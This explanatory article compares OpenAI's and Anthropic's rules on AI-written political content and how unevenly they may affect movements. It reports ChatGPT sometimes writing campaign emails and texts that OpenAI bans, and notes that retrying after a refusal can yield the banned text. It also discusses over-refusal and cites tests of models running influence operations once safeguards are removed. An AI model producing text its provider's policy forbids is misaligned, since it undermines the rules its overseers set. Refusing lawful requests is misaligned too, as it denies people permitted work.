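# How AI companies' rules on political content affect which movements can use AI

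## What restricts political use of AI, and how can a neutral rule have unequal effects?

AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude can draft a speech, summarise a bill or write a different letter to every voter in a town. The companies that develop the models and set the terms of their use, known as providers, limit some of that work. Each publishes a usage policy, which lists what users may not do, and can restrict or close the accounts of people who break it. The political clauses deal mostly with campaigning, lobbying and influence operations. Campaigning is advocacy for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, though definitions vary by provider. Lobbying is any attempt to influence legislators' or officials' decisions. An influence operation is an organised attempt to shape opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it.

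OpenAI says in its help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions* that its rules are meant to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI. Such rules treat every cause alike on paper, but it is harder to tell whether they do in practice. A party with communications staff loses little when a chatbot won't write its leaflets, while a volunteer group may have to go without them.

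### Five places where a request can fail

In a hypothetical case, a tenants' association wants voters to back a local ballot measure that would cap rent increases. Its volunteers have knocked on doors and kept notes. Six days before the vote, they ask a chatbot to write 500 text messages, each tailored to a particular resident, such as a pensioner whose rent went up by a fifth or a student who never got a deposit back.

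The association needs an account before it can make that request, and the provider decides who gets one. Anthropic keeps a list of supported regions and bars users from passing access to people outside them. OpenAI requires identity or age verification for some accounts and may disable accounts whose holders don't complete it. A user who fails these checks sees a rejected sign-up or a notice about documents, with no mention of politics. Most tenants' groups in a rich democracy would get through, but an organiser without identity documents might not.

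The next point on this path is the usage policy, which the provider's staff write and users see only if they look it up. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, ban political campaigning and lobbying for everyone. According to the help page, the ban covers individually tailored campaign messages even if a person reviews each one before it is sent, so the tenants' request breaks the rules. If they had addressed the 500 messages to city councillors, the ban on lobbying would have applied. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which the terms-tracking site ConductAtlas dates to November 12, 2026, has no general ban on either activity and focuses on deception. It therefore probably allows tenants to write truthfully under their own name, as long as the messages do not amount to spam. A policy works by deterring people or through the other points on this path, since it does not itself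 change what appears on the screen.

If the tenants go ahead anyway, the first response they get depends on how the provider trained the model. Anthropic trains Claude using *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a long description of the values and behaviour the company intends. OpenAI's equivalent, the *Model Spec* (2025), tells its models to write political persuasion for a broad audience but not to help manipulate the views of specific people or demographic groups. Users and developers cannot switch off the prohibition on manipulation. In one of the document's examples, a user wants a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor, and the model should decline and offer an untargeted letter.

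Another worked example in the *Model Spec* suggests that OpenAI's rule covers tailored political persuasion even when the person being persuaded asks for it. A 41-year-old father asks the model to change his mind about a candidate, and the model should give him relevant facts and general arguments rather than persuasion tailored to him. The tenants could object that mentioning a man's actual rent rise manipulates nobody, but the association would most likely still get one good general message and an explanation of why it was not getting 500 tailored ones. This version of the *Model Spec* dates from October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later updates, in December 2025 and August 2026, and mention no change to this rule.

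A model refuses when it openly says it will not do what the user asked, and deflects when it avoids the task without saying so, for instance by discussing the history of rent control instead. The reply to the tenants would fall somewhere between full help and a refusal. OpenAI has deliberately moved towards replies like this. In September 2025 it changed the refusal style in the *Model Spec* to what it calls "safe completion", which is meant to be more helpful and more open about where the limits are.

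The reply depends on the system prompt as well as on training. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that whoever runs the chatbot places before the conversation. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes using one to include instructions on political neutrality in every conversation on Claude.ai, the company's own site. If the tenants use a texting app that another company built on the same model, that company's instructions also affect the reply, which may differ.

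A safeguard filter is a separate automated system, controlled by the provider, that checks requests or replies and can block them regardless of what the model would do. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists classifiers (programs that sort text into permitted and suspect), blocklists and other models among its tools, and says that staff review some of what these flag. When a filter blocks something, the user gets a shortened reply or none, but a flag alone changes nothing on the screen, so the tenants would not know they had been flagged.

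The last point at which a provider can step in comes later, sometimes after the messages have gone out. In a 2024 report, OpenAI described an automated system that tracks each account's violations and warns the user. A temporary suspension or permanent closure can follow, usually by email with a link for appeals. Anthropic may also slow an account down. Providers use these powers against much bigger targets than tenants. Zimmermann (2026), in *OpenAI bans 'false front' influence operations in Russia and Iran*, reported one such round of bans in October. The main harm to a campaign comes from the timing. OpenAI's help page on closures sets no deadline for deciding an appeal, and an account restored a week after the vote is of little use to the campaign.

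Whether the model refuses a request is therefore a poor guide to whether the user has broken the rules. Anthropic tells users that running into a block does not by itself mean they have broken its policy. With OpenAI, a user can break the policy without being refused. The model is supposed to write a persuasive speech for a candidate when asked, but a user who then has it turn that speech into a thousand emails has broken the usage policy, possibly without any refusal. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the *Model Spec* covers the model, while usage policies, monitoring and enforcement are separate layers of the product. OpenAI has also come to rely more on those other layers. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported, OpenAI stopped testing its models before release for the risk that they could persuade or manipulate people, and said it would rely on its terms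 of service and on monitoring.

A group can avoid most of these restrictions by using an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run without an account with the developer. OpenAI released two in August 2025. The developer can't monitor the group's use of the model or cut off its access. But the model keeps its trained behaviour, and the group has to find the hardware and a volunteer who can set it up.

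### Uneven wording, uneven application, uneven effect

People who call these limits unfair may have quite different complaints in mind, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Sometimes a rule has unequal effects because of its wording or its exceptions. An earlier Anthropic usage policy, whose broad ban the company narrowed in August 2025, prohibited advocacy for any "issue or position" as well as for candidates and parties. A disability-rights movement that endorsed nobody therefore counted as campaigning. It would not count under OpenAI's current definition, which covers only candidates, parties and ballot measures, though OpenAI's ban on lobbying might still apply. Anthropic may also agree tailored restrictions with certain government customers, and OpenAI may grant approved partners exemptions case by case. Neither company presents this as a way around the limits on political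 work, but a ministry can seek negotiated terms that people protesting against it probably cannot. Anyone can find this kind of unevenness by reading the documents, and the provider can fix it by redrafting them.

Uneven application is harder to find because the text of the rule looks fine. A model might write a letter for a landlords' association but refuse an identical one for the tenants, without anyone at the provider intending it. OpenAI gives several reasons why its models depart from the *Model Spec*: training lags behind the latest text, it can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, it cannot cover every situation, and a model may behave well in training for reasons that do not carry over to new cases. Any of these could affect one cause more than another. A common result is over-refusal, where a model refuses a request that is lawful and within the provider's rules. Researchers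 look at whether refusals rise with a request's collective-action potential, meaning how far it would help people organise or mobilise together rather than state an opinion. A model that writes essays in favour of rent caps but refuses to draw up a rota for a rent strike would show that pattern.

A rule can also have unequal effects even when its wording is neutral and every model and filter applies it perfectly. In a hypothetical example, a provider bans the use of its model for mass campaign messages, and defines campaigning as advocacy for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Three groups each want to send 500 tailored messages in the next six days. Writing them by hand, at six minutes per message, would take each group 50 hours.

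- A political party has five paid writers. They put in ten hours each and finish on the second day.
- A volunteer ballot campaign has three people with two free hours each evening. In six evenings they manage 36 hours, which is 360 messages. The other 140 residents hear nothing.
- A movement that wants a ministry to keep rural clinics open backs no candidate and has no measure on any ballot. The ban does not cover it. It uses the model and finishes in an afternoon.

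If the provider extends the ban to lobbying, nothing changes for the party or the ballot campaign, because both are writing to voters. The clinics movement, however, can no longer use AI for its main tactic, writing to officials. If it has only one volunteer working the same two hours an evening, it gets 120 letters out. The added rule applies to everyone who writes to officials, whatever their cause, but of these three groups it affects only the clinics movement.

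The same ban can look like a burden on small groups or a protection for them, depending on who would use the tool most. Suppose the party also holds a list of 200,000 voters. Its five writers, working by hand for eight hours a day, could reach 2,400 of them in the six days, while the ballot campaign could reach 360. That gives the party a lead of less than seven to one. Without the ban, the party could write to all 200,000 and the ballot campaign to its 500, and the lead would grow to 400 to one. The volunteers therefore send 140 fewer messages under the ban, but the party's lead over them is much smaller. These counts don't measure how many voters change their minds, so they can't settle which situation is better for the volunteers.

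### Why raw refusal rates mislead

Researchers can test the complaint of uneven application more directly than any other, by sending a model many requests and counting refusals. If it refuses 30% of requests about one cause and 10% about another, the difference may reflect bias, but it can also arise without bias for or against either cause.

A model may refuse one movement more often than another because their requests differ in risk. For example, a model might refuse 5% of requests for speeches and 60% of requests for individually targeted messages, whoever is asking. If supporters of one cause send 90 requests for speeches and 10 for targeted messages, it refuses about 10.5% of them overall. If supporters of another cause send 50 of each, it refuses about 32.5%. The refusal rates differ by 22 percentage points even though the model applies the same standards to both groups.

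Researchers usually control for differences in what people ask by running a matched-pair test, in which they send two requests that are identical except for one feature, such as the cause or the country. The refusal gap is the difference between the two refusal rates, in percentage points. But replacing one movement's name with another's can change the real risk, for example if one of the two has an armed wing or a record of threatening officials. Someone therefore still has to judge whether the two requests deserved the same answer.

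Chance can also make a model appear to treat two causes unequally. Models usually generate text with some randomness, so a model may refuse a request once and fully help with the same request later. If a model's true refusal rate is 20% for both causes and a researcher sends 20 requests about each, luck alone will produce a gap of 15 percentage points or more in nearly a third of such tests. With 1,000 requests about each cause, luck would almost never produce a gap that large. Complaints about unequal treatment often circulate as a screenshot of one refusal next to one helpful answer, which is a sample of only one request per cause.

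A model's general caution can also look like bias against a cause. If one model refuses 40% of requests from housing campaigners and another refuses 10%, the first may refuse more requests from everyone. A test for bias should compare how the same model treats similar requests from other people. A model that refuses 40% of requests from tenants and 40% from landlords has no refusal gap between them, though it may well have a serious over-refusal problem. To distinguish over-refusal from sensible caution, a tester needs to know which requests the model should have refused. Anthropic's election tests make this distinction by including 300 harmful requests and 300 legitimate ones.

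These are all reasons to doubt a gap that a test has found. A test that finds no gap can also mislead, because refusals are only part of what users experience. A model might refuse both causes equally often but write a sharp, usable letter for one and a bland letter for the other. It might also deflect a request in a way that a simple count would record as an answer. The tenants' single general message is hard to classify, because one researcher would record it as help and another as a refusal to write the 500 messages the association had asked for.

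## What do the written rules allow campaigns and movements to do?

Whether a refusal counts as over-refusal depends on what the provider permits. OpenAI bans campaigning and lobbying, even when people do them honestly. Anthropic had a similar ban until September 2025. Its rules now focus on deception, a change it made in two steps, the second on November 12, 2026.

### OpenAI bans campaign messages but allows much campaign work

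The political clause in OpenAI's usage policies is a single line that bans "political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference, or demobilization activities". The policies do not define lobbying or demobilisation, which usually means discouraging people from voting. The latest revision does not seem to have changed any of this. Its changelog entry covers model training, children, high-stakes decisions and national security, and a copy of the policies from November 7, 2025 has the same words at the start of the clause.

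The changelog also records how OpenAI used to control what developers built. In February 2021 it clarified that they could not use its models for tweet and Instagram generators. Until November 2022 developers had to register their applications, after which OpenAI relied on automated and manual monitoring instead. An advocacy group that builds a texting tool no longer has to register it, but may not find out that OpenAI objects until it already relies on the tool. OpenAI merged its rules on content with its rules on uses in February 2023, added guidance for particular services in January 2024, and adopted one set of rules for all its products in October 2025.

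The detail is in OpenAI's help article. Campaigning there means producing or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, in text, audio or images. The advocacy can be implied, and the sender need not belong to an official campaign or a registered advocacy group. OpenAI gives examples of what campaigns and advocates may do:

- write internal memos, briefings and plans, and organise events
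- summarise polling, research and public records for internal use
- analyse data for budgets, campaign operations and policy
- get help with coding, cybersecurity, legal compliance and accessibility
- draft speeches, scripts and talking points, or think up slogans, for a person to deliver

It also gives examples of what nobody may do:

- create campaign emails, texts, direct messages or robocalls, or automate sending them
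- create campaign posts and comments, or personalise ads
- tailor campaign messages to individuals or groups, even if a person reviews each one
- work out which voter, donor or supporter should get which message
- build a public chatbot that talks to voters, donors or journalists for a campaign
- make fake endorsements, testimonials, voter letters or comments

Only the last of these necessarily involves deception. The rest mostly concern how the words reach people. A candidate may use ChatGPT to draft a speech for a rally of 5,000, but probably not an email to 500 supporters. A campaign may analyse turnout by district, but it may not ask which residents should get messages about rent.

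OpenAI does not define "scaled" with a number, so it is unclear whether some ordinary tasks are allowed. One email from a volunteer to a neighbour hardly seems scaled, but OpenAI lists campaign emails as a prohibited example without setting a minimum. Slogans are allowed if someone will deliver them, but it is unclear whether printing one on a placard counts as delivery. Translation is even harder to classify. OpenAI tells campaigns to ask whether they are setting up a process that "creates or adapts scaled messaging content", and translating a leaflet into six languages looks like adapting it. But OpenAI also allows accessibility work, and a volunteer could reasonably think that includes translation.

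The company says it has these rules because society needs time to adapt to AI, but it gives no end date and doesn't describe what adaptation would look like.

### How Anthropic moved from campaigning to deception

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), which took effect that September, banned targeted campaigns to influence elections or referendums, along with "political advocacy or lobbying". These bans applied only to business uses, so they did not cover someone using the chatbot at home to write to a senator. Separate rules against disinformation campaigns and pretending to be human applied to everyone.

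The next version, effective June 6, 2024, applied the political bans to every user. Anthropic prohibited promoting any "political candidate, party, issue or position" and soliciting votes, money or public support for a political entity. It defined lobbying as trying to influence officials, legislators or regulators on policy, and expressly included direct communication with them. An update to Anthropic's *Preparing for global elections in 2024* described the change as clearer definitions of activities the company already prohibited, but for individual users it went well beyond clarification. A nurse who asked Claude for help with a letter urging the health minister to hire more staff would now have broken the rules twice, by advocating a position and by contacting an official.

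Anthropic's *U.S. elections readiness* (2024), published a month before that year's presidential election, confirmed the broad reading. People could not use Claude to promote a specific candidate, party or issue, or to ask for votes or donations.

Anthropic dropped the blanket ban in August 2025, effective September 15. It said the ban had seemed appropriate when the effects of AI-generated content on democracy were unknown, and that it still took those risks seriously. But users had told it that the ban hindered policy research, civic education and political writing. The new policy prohibited political uses that were deceptive, disrupted democratic processes, or involved targeting voters.

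The targeting rule lasted 14 months. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026), published on the marketing news site PPC Land, compares the old and new policies and quotes the deleted clause, which barred "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". The clause would probably have barred the tenants' association's 500 texts, which drew on notes about individual residents. Campaigners could easily have missed it, because when Anthropic summarised its election rules earlier in 2026, it mentioned deceptive campaigns, fake content, voter fraud, interference with voting systems and misleading information about voting, but not targeting.

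The deleted clause could also have applied to nonpartisan work. For example, a nonprofit might use registration records to send each household its polling place and opening hours in Spanish, Somali or Vietnamese. It would arguably be personalising messages to voters based on individual data, even though it only wants them to know where to vote.

At the same time, Anthropic wrote a longer section on deception. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) reports that state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. The company already prohibited this, but the rules were spread across sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. They are now in one place and apply to commercial as well as political deception.

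Under the new section, Anthropic bars people from using fake personas or organisations to mislead others about where a message comes from or how many people hold a view. They also may not hide who sponsors a message meant to influence the public or officials, spread content through outlets that only look independent, or build tools for such campaigns. A separate section on democratic processes prohibits false information about candidates, parties, policies and voting. It also prohibits using deception or intimidation to keep people from voting, and helping to disrupt elections.

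Under that section, users also may not generate automated messages to voters or officials at scale if the messages "conceal their artificial origin". Anthropic does not explain in the policy whether leaving out a label counts as concealment, or whether a message is still automated once a volunteer has checked and sent it. A cautious tenants' group would add a line saying it had used AI.

Another change in November may matter to movements that publish their own news. Rijo notes that Anthropic no longer treats automatically generated content for publication as a high-risk use. The earlier policy required human review of such content and disclosure that AI was used. A strike committee could therefore automate its bulletin with fewer formal steps, though the rules on false information still apply.

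### Six tasks under three sets of rules

The table applies the rules' wording to six common tasks, assuming the sender is honest and uses its own name. "Probably" and "unclear" mark entries where the wording leaves doubt.

| Task | OpenAI, from November 20, 2026 | Anthropic, from June 6, 2024 | Anthropic, from November 12, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email asking a mailing list to vote for a candidate | Banned as campaign messaging | Banned as promoting a candidate | Allowed, but automated mass messages must not hide that AI produced them |
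| Leaflet for a ballot measure | Probably banned if meant for many voters | Banned as promoting a position | Allowed |
| Petition to a legislator | Probably banned as lobbying | Banned as lobbying | Allowed if the signatures are real |
| Public call to join a peaceful protest against a government policy | Probably allowed if it does not oppose a candidate, party or ballot measure; unclear if it aims to sway legislators | Banned as promoting a political position | Allowed |
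| Leaflet asking co-workers to join a union | Probably allowed, since a union is not a candidate, party or ballot measure | Unclear, because a workplace dispute may or may not be "political" | Allowed |
| Text reminding people to register to vote | Probably allowed if neutral; banned if it implies support for a candidate | Probably allowed if neutral | Allowed if accurate, with the same condition on automated mass messages |

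OpenAI's wording restricts protest calls less than petitions, although a protest call can do more to mobilise people. So even if OpenAI enforced its rules perfectly, the strictest limits would not always fall on the requests that could do most to help people act together.

### Who depends on the restricted tactics?

OpenAI allows scripts that a person will deliver, so its rule is less restrictive for movements that talk to people face to face. A church network or a union with hundreds of canvassers can use ChatGPT to write doorstep scripts, train volunteers on them and plan their routes. Disabled organisers who work mostly from home, or emigrants scattered across a dozen time zones who vote in their home country's elections, may do nearly all their persuading by text and email, and OpenAI prohibits using its models for campaign texts and emails.

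OpenAI's definition of campaigning also depends on where a dispute is decided. Two groups in neighbouring US states might support the same abortion law, with the question on the ballot in one state and before a court in the other. Mass messages about the ballot question count as campaigning, but the group in the other state can send its supporters much the same arguments without meeting the definition. Timing matters too, since the same message in favour of rent caps may be acceptable in March and count as campaigning in June, once the measure has qualified for the ballot.

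An issue group can also end up campaigning for or against a candidate without naming one. For example, the movement to save rural clinics might send a mass text two weeks before an election asking residents, who know how their officeholders voted, to remember who voted to close the clinics. Movements that criticise officeholders are more likely to end up campaigning this way than movements that promote a service or a change in personal habits.

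Anthropic's current rules don't restrict these tactics, but they make things harder for groups that have a reason to hide. Workers who want a union may fear being fired if they sign a leaflet. Undocumented migrants may speak through a friendly organisation instead of under their own names. A charity may pay for a campaign but want local residents to be its public face. Some of this is ordinary discretion, and some is astroturfing, which means making a sponsored campaign look like spontaneous public support. Anthropic prohibits intentionally concealing the sponsor of a message meant to influence opinion, with no exception for people who would be in danger if they were named. Its impersonation rule does have an exception, for clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction.

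An unsigned leaflet does not necessarily break these rules. A worker who writes "some of us on the night shift" has hidden a name but told the truth about who is speaking. If the same worker invents nine colleagues, each with a different story, the leaflet misleads readers about how much support the union has. The policy fits this distinction reasonably well when a few workers act alone, but less well when an outside body pays for the work, because naming the sponsor may be enough to expose everyone involved.

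Rules that don't mention politics can also restrict movements. OpenAI does not let people offer an AI tool that gives tailored advice requiring a licence unless a licensed professional is suitably involved. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review individual legal advice before someone relies on it. Both companies' rules should allow a general guide to protesters' rights, but a chatbot that tells arrested protesters what to do in their own cases needs a lawyer's involvement. A large civil liberties organisation will find a lawyer more easily than a student group will.

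### When unpaid citizens count as lobbyists

OpenAI bans lobbying without limiting the ban to people who are paid to do it. On a natural reading, the ban covers anyone who tries to influence a legislator, including a parent who wants a crossing guard outside a school. The US Lobbying Disclosure Act, by contrast, deals with paid lobbyists.

OpenAI may not intend this. It lets advocates use ChatGPT to draft remarks for a person to deliver, so the parent could presumably read a drafted statement aloud at a council meeting. But the help article defines campaigning and not lobbying, which it mentions as a separate restriction, so the parent cannot tell whether they may also email the statement to the council. Either the ban is broad enough to stop people writing to their representatives, or it has limits that OpenAI has not set out in these documents.

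If the permission for spoken remarks covers lobbying, it helps professionals most. A trade association's lobbyist can use ChatGPT to summarise a bill, prepare an internal briefing and rehearse talking points for a meeting with a senator. A pensioner who can't get a meeting can only send a letter, which the permission doesn't cover. If the permission doesn't cover lobbying, neither may use ChatGPT to make their case, but the lobbyist still has the meeting and a paid staff to prepare for it.

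Anthropic's 2024 version was at least clear, because it named direct communication with officials, but it was also severe, because that included a pensioner writing to an official. The current version has no general ban on approaching officials but regulates how people do it. Any number of residents may use Claude to write to the council about a clinic closure, but they may not use it to write letters from invented neighbours.

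### Rules about elections where elections are not free

Both companies wrote their rules in terms of candidates, parties, ballots and voting procedures. These terms work differently in a country where one party always wins. There, a mass message criticising the government is hard to separate from one criticising the party, so OpenAI's definition would probably cover it. A ministry that sends texts praising its new dam might promote the party just as effectively without mentioning it. OpenAI's definition includes implied advocacy, so it could cover those texts too, but someone at the company would need to know enough about local politics to see the implication.

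OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules seem to differ on election boycotts. In a competitive election, a drive to keep people at home usually works against some group of voters, but where the result is fixed in advance, staying at home may be the only safe way to object. OpenAI bans "demobilization activities" without defining them. An open call for a boycott fits the ordinary meaning of that term, so an opposition group that argues honestly for one is probably outside OpenAI's rules. The same group should be within Anthropic's rules, which prohibit people from suppressing turnout or discouraging legitimate participation only when they use deception or intimidation.

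The comparison looks less favourable to Anthropic after a rigged vote. Its policy prohibits helping to disrupt electoral or civic processes, including vote counting and certification. That ban would cover protesters who block the certification of a fraudulent result as well as a mob that blocks the certification of an honest one. The prohibition on false information about elections has a similar weakness. If the election authority announces one result and the opposition's own count gives another, the policy does not explain how to decide which is false.

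Anthropic's policy also gives dissidents some protection. Governments may not use Claude to find content to censor or to identify anonymous critics so they can harass or monitor them, although Anthropic may agree to different terms with certain government customers. But anonymity matters most to activists in these countries, and the rule about sponsors affects them most. An exile group that pays for an independent news site back home may need to hide the payment to keep the site's reporters out of prison. Those reporters may be unable to open an account because of Anthropic's list of supported regions, but exiles often can, and they would have to follow the rules.

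### Banning an activity or banning deception

Both companies ban deception. OpenAI prohibits deceit, spam and impersonation in the same list as campaigning and lobbying. They differ on whether a provider should also ban some political activity that deceives nobody.

A ban on an activity is easier to enforce than a ban on deception because the provider can see the activity. If a user asks for a fundraising email for a mayoral candidate, a filter only has to recognise the type of text. Deception often depends on facts outside the conversation. For example, a letter from a retired nurse to her councillor can be otherwise accurate but fraudulent because the nurse doesn't exist. Large operations leave traces, such as a request for 300 letters in 300 voices or many accounts doing the same work, but a careful operator can spread the requests out so that each one looks innocent.

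A provider that bans campaigning also makes fewer judgements about political truth. It can turn down a request for a leaflet about immigration without deciding whether the figures in it are misleading. Anthropic allows such leaflets but prohibits misleading information about policies, so it sometimes has to make that decision, using staff and filters. People who already think the company favours one side are unlikely to trust its decisions.

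Honest messages may also do harm in large numbers. Letters to a legislator have been useful partly because they take effort, and someone who spends an evening writing one probably cares about the subject. If 40,000 constituents can each send an eloquent letter after ten seconds' work, the legislator learns much less about how strongly any of them feels. A ban on deception doesn't prevent this, since every sender is real and means what the letter says. But writing a letter unaided has always depended on free time, schooling and fluency in the official language as well as conviction, and people short of those three have the most to gain from help.

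The main objection to an activity ban is that it mostly restricts honest campaigners. OpenAI already prohibits deceit and impersonation, so the only work the campaigning clause newly prohibits is honest work. A volunteer treasurer who reads the terms may give up on the newsletter, while someone running fake accounts for a foreign ministry was already breaking the rules and has little reason to care about another one.

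OpenAI could answer that the clause makes enforcement easier, because the company can close an account that sends out thousands of campaign messages without proving that the senders are fake. This is a serious argument, and the clause is worth having if it stops many deceptive campaigns that the deceit rule would have missed and if few honest groups lose much by it. Readers can't tell from the wording of the rules whether either is true.

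Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 0.51% of US conversations on Claude.ai were specifically about elections or voting, while requests that broke the company's election rules made up about 0.002%. That is roughly one violation for every 255 conversations about elections, which suggests that a rule aimed at abuse leaves nearly all ordinary political use unaffected. But 0.002% of the whole sample is only five conversations, too few for a reliable rate. The figure also comes from the consumer app, whereas an organised operation might use Claude through its own software, and a single conversation can produce material for thousands of posts.

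A deception rule can also be misapplied to honest users, because the provider often has to infer intent. Rijo points out that Anthropic used to reserve the right to act when it learned of a violation and now reserves it when it suspects one. It also added milder responses, including a warning. Suspicion may be a reasonable standard for fake accounts, since their owners rarely admit to running them. But a real grassroots campaign can look like a fake one, with many new accounts, similar wording and a sudden burst of activity before a vote. Neither policy specifies how carefully the company must tell the two apart, so that depends on enforcement.

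Anthropic's present position is most open to challenge on targeting. In August 2025 the company contrasted legitimate political work with "misleading or invasive" activity, and it continued to prohibit voter targeting. A message built from a voter's personal data can be invasive without being misleading. The current policy still prohibits misusing private information such as health data, so a campaign could not add stolen medical files to a lawfully obtained list of public voter records and ask Claude to write to each patient. It could use the public records alone. This helps the tenants reach 500 residents and a national party reach millions, and the deception rules apply to either group only if it lies or hides who it is.

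OpenAI's request for more time better justifies a temporary rule than a permanent one. Anthropic also began with a precautionary ban. It applied the ban to every user for about 15 months, then narrowed it after hearing what legitimate work it prevented. OpenAI could reasonably decide to wait longer despite that experience. But without a date or a test for when the public has adapted, movements can't plan for the restriction to end, and critics can't check whether the reason for it still holds.

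## How consistently are the rules enforced?

In late July and early August 2026, Washington Post journalists asked ChatGPT for fundraising texts aimed at mothers, on behalf of a female veteran running for office, and it wrote several. When they tried the same prompt about a month later, it declined to write for "a demographic group such as moms" but offered general fundraising language. When they asked for an email seeking donations to a particular candidate, ChatGPT sometimes wrote it, then refused the same prompt later that day. The Post published its analysis in September, and Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026) quotes it at length.

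OpenAI bars campaigns from using ChatGPT for either texts or emails. The change in how ChatGPT handled the texts may have been deliberate, since OpenAI updated the *Model Spec* in August and may also have changed the model or a filter. An update is less likely to explain the email, because the answers differed within a day. That difference is more likely due to chance, with the mismatch between what the *Model Spec* permits and what the usage policies ban perhaps contributing.

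A few prompts from journalists show that ChatGPT sometimes helps with work OpenAI prohibits, but not how often. If it refused to write the donation email half the time, two attempts would produce one email and one refusal in 50% of such tests. If it refused only a tenth of the time, 18% of tests would still have that result. The journalists saw only the replies, so they couldn't tell whether OpenAI had flagged their account. Both prompts were for candidates, so the tests don't show whether ChatGPT treats one cause worse than another.

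Enforcement seems to have been weaker in 2023. That year the Post asked ChatGPT for messages urging suburban women in their 40s to vote for Donald Trump and city dwellers in their 20s to vote for Joe Biden. ChatGPT wrote them immediately, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies*. OpenAI had said in April that it was developing a classifier to flag requests for large volumes of campaign or lobbying text. The Mozilla Foundation also generated personalised campaign ads in about five minutes with an ordinary paid account. The refusals in 2026 suggest that OpenAI has tightened enforcement since then. But when refusals are inconsistent, users who try again are more likely to get the text they want than users who accept the first refusal.

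### Campaigns pay for ChatGPT but say little about how they use it

The Post also reviewed campaign finance filings and found that 39 congressional candidates reported paying for an OpenAI subscription during the election cycle, as did about 30 political action committees and parties. The Republican National Committee paid the most, roughly $9,700. Two candidates said in their filings that they used the subscription for advertising, which OpenAI prohibits. Another disclosed using AI to draft and personalise political messages or create synthetic media, but didn't name the software.

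Most of these customers may have broken no rules, because OpenAI allows much behind-the-scenes campaign work. The filings probably also miss a lot of use. A volunteer's free account creates no payment to report, and a consultant's subscription may be reported only as part of a larger fee. Political consultants told the Post that the disclosures understate how many candidates use AI to write to voters. Campaigns have a reason to keep quiet about using AI, since studies have found that voters are less likely to trust messages they know are AI-generated.

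In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants, 57% of respondents said they used AI for work every day, up from 34% a year earlier. They said they used it mostly for internal tasks, but Eric Wilson, a Republican digital strategist who has advised campaigns on AI, told the Post that people mostly use it for emails, ad copy and scripts. He added that nobody will advertise the fact. Both accounts could be true if consultants count drafting as internal work. The survey covers AI tools in general, so it doesn't measure how many consultants break OpenAI's rules.

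Wilson thinks the rules can seem arbitrary or contradictory. For example, a campaign may use ChatGPT to develop its policy on early-childhood education, but not to write a social media post promoting that policy. This criticism is only partly fair, because OpenAI wants to limit mass messages to voters, not the work behind them. Wilson's clients would also benefit from looser rules. But if ChatGPT wrote a campaign's donation email in the morning and refused in the afternoon, the campaign could reasonably call that arbitrary, even if it agreed with the rule.

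### Anthropic's tests are larger but don't separate causes

In April 2026 Anthropic reported how two of its models had handled 600 of its own election prompts. Half were harmful, such as requests for election misinformation, and half were legitimate, such as requests for campaign content or material on civic engagement. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time, or with about one mistake in 600.

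These scores are not comparable with the Post's results. Anthropic counts honest campaign content as legitimate, so Claude scores well by writing it, whereas ChatGPT broke OpenAI's usage policies by writing a donation email. Anthropic also wrote the prompts and decided which answers were appropriate. The scores therefore measure how well Claude follows Anthropic's policy, not whether that policy is fair.

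The models did less well when the misuse was spread over a conversation. In simulated exchanges that copied the step-by-step tactics of an influence operation, Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90%. Anthropic notes that the public versions run with extra monitoring and a system prompt. It also tested whether its models could plan and run such an operation by themselves. With training and safeguards in place, the latest models refused nearly every task. When Anthropic removed the safeguards to measure raw ability, Opus 4.7 and another model, Mythos Preview, completed more than half. Preventing this misuse without blocking honest organising therefore depends largely on how accurately the safeguards distinguish between the two.

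Anthropic gave one overall score per model for the 600 prompts, with no results by cause or language. A high overall score can hide a problem for a small movement. Suppose that ten of the 300 legitimate prompts concern one movement and the model's true refusal rate for that movement is 20%. The model would have about a one in nine chance of answering all ten, in which case the test would show no problem. Anthropic based the prompts on how people talk to Claude about elections, so the test is realistic but probably includes few unusual causes or less common languages. Because it tests election rules, it may not include any strike notices or calls to protest.

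Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) describes tests of whether Claude treated different candidates and issues alike, but doesn't give the results. The company tested regularly before elections in India, South Africa, Mexico, the United Kingdom, France and the European Union. During the US election period, it tested responses to misinformation narratives every day. Anthropic was therefore more likely to find a fault quickly if it affected American users.

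Anthropic's October 2026 analysis found that users very rarely broke its election rules, but it can't show how many honest requests Claude refused. Anthropic also drew the sample from a fairly quiet week, when 5.75% of US conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that this share was about 10% on Election Day, and that more than 5% of conversations were specifically about elections or voting, around ten times the October figure. Anthropic reported that misuse remained rare, which is plausible, but a low rate of detected misuse could also mean that the company missed some.

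### The accounts that companies close

OpenAI first publicly enforced its rules on political content in 2024, against a chatbot that anyone could have found. A start-up called Delphi had built Dean.Bot, which imitated Dean Phillips, a Minnesota congressman running for president. Its client was a super PAC supporting Phillips, an outside group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. OpenAI barred Delphi from its platform. The Verge Today's *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action* classes the case as misinformation, but the policy Delphi broke also banned ordinary campaigning. The super PAC reportedly planned to try again with an open-source model, so the ban may have hurt Delphi more than the super PAC.

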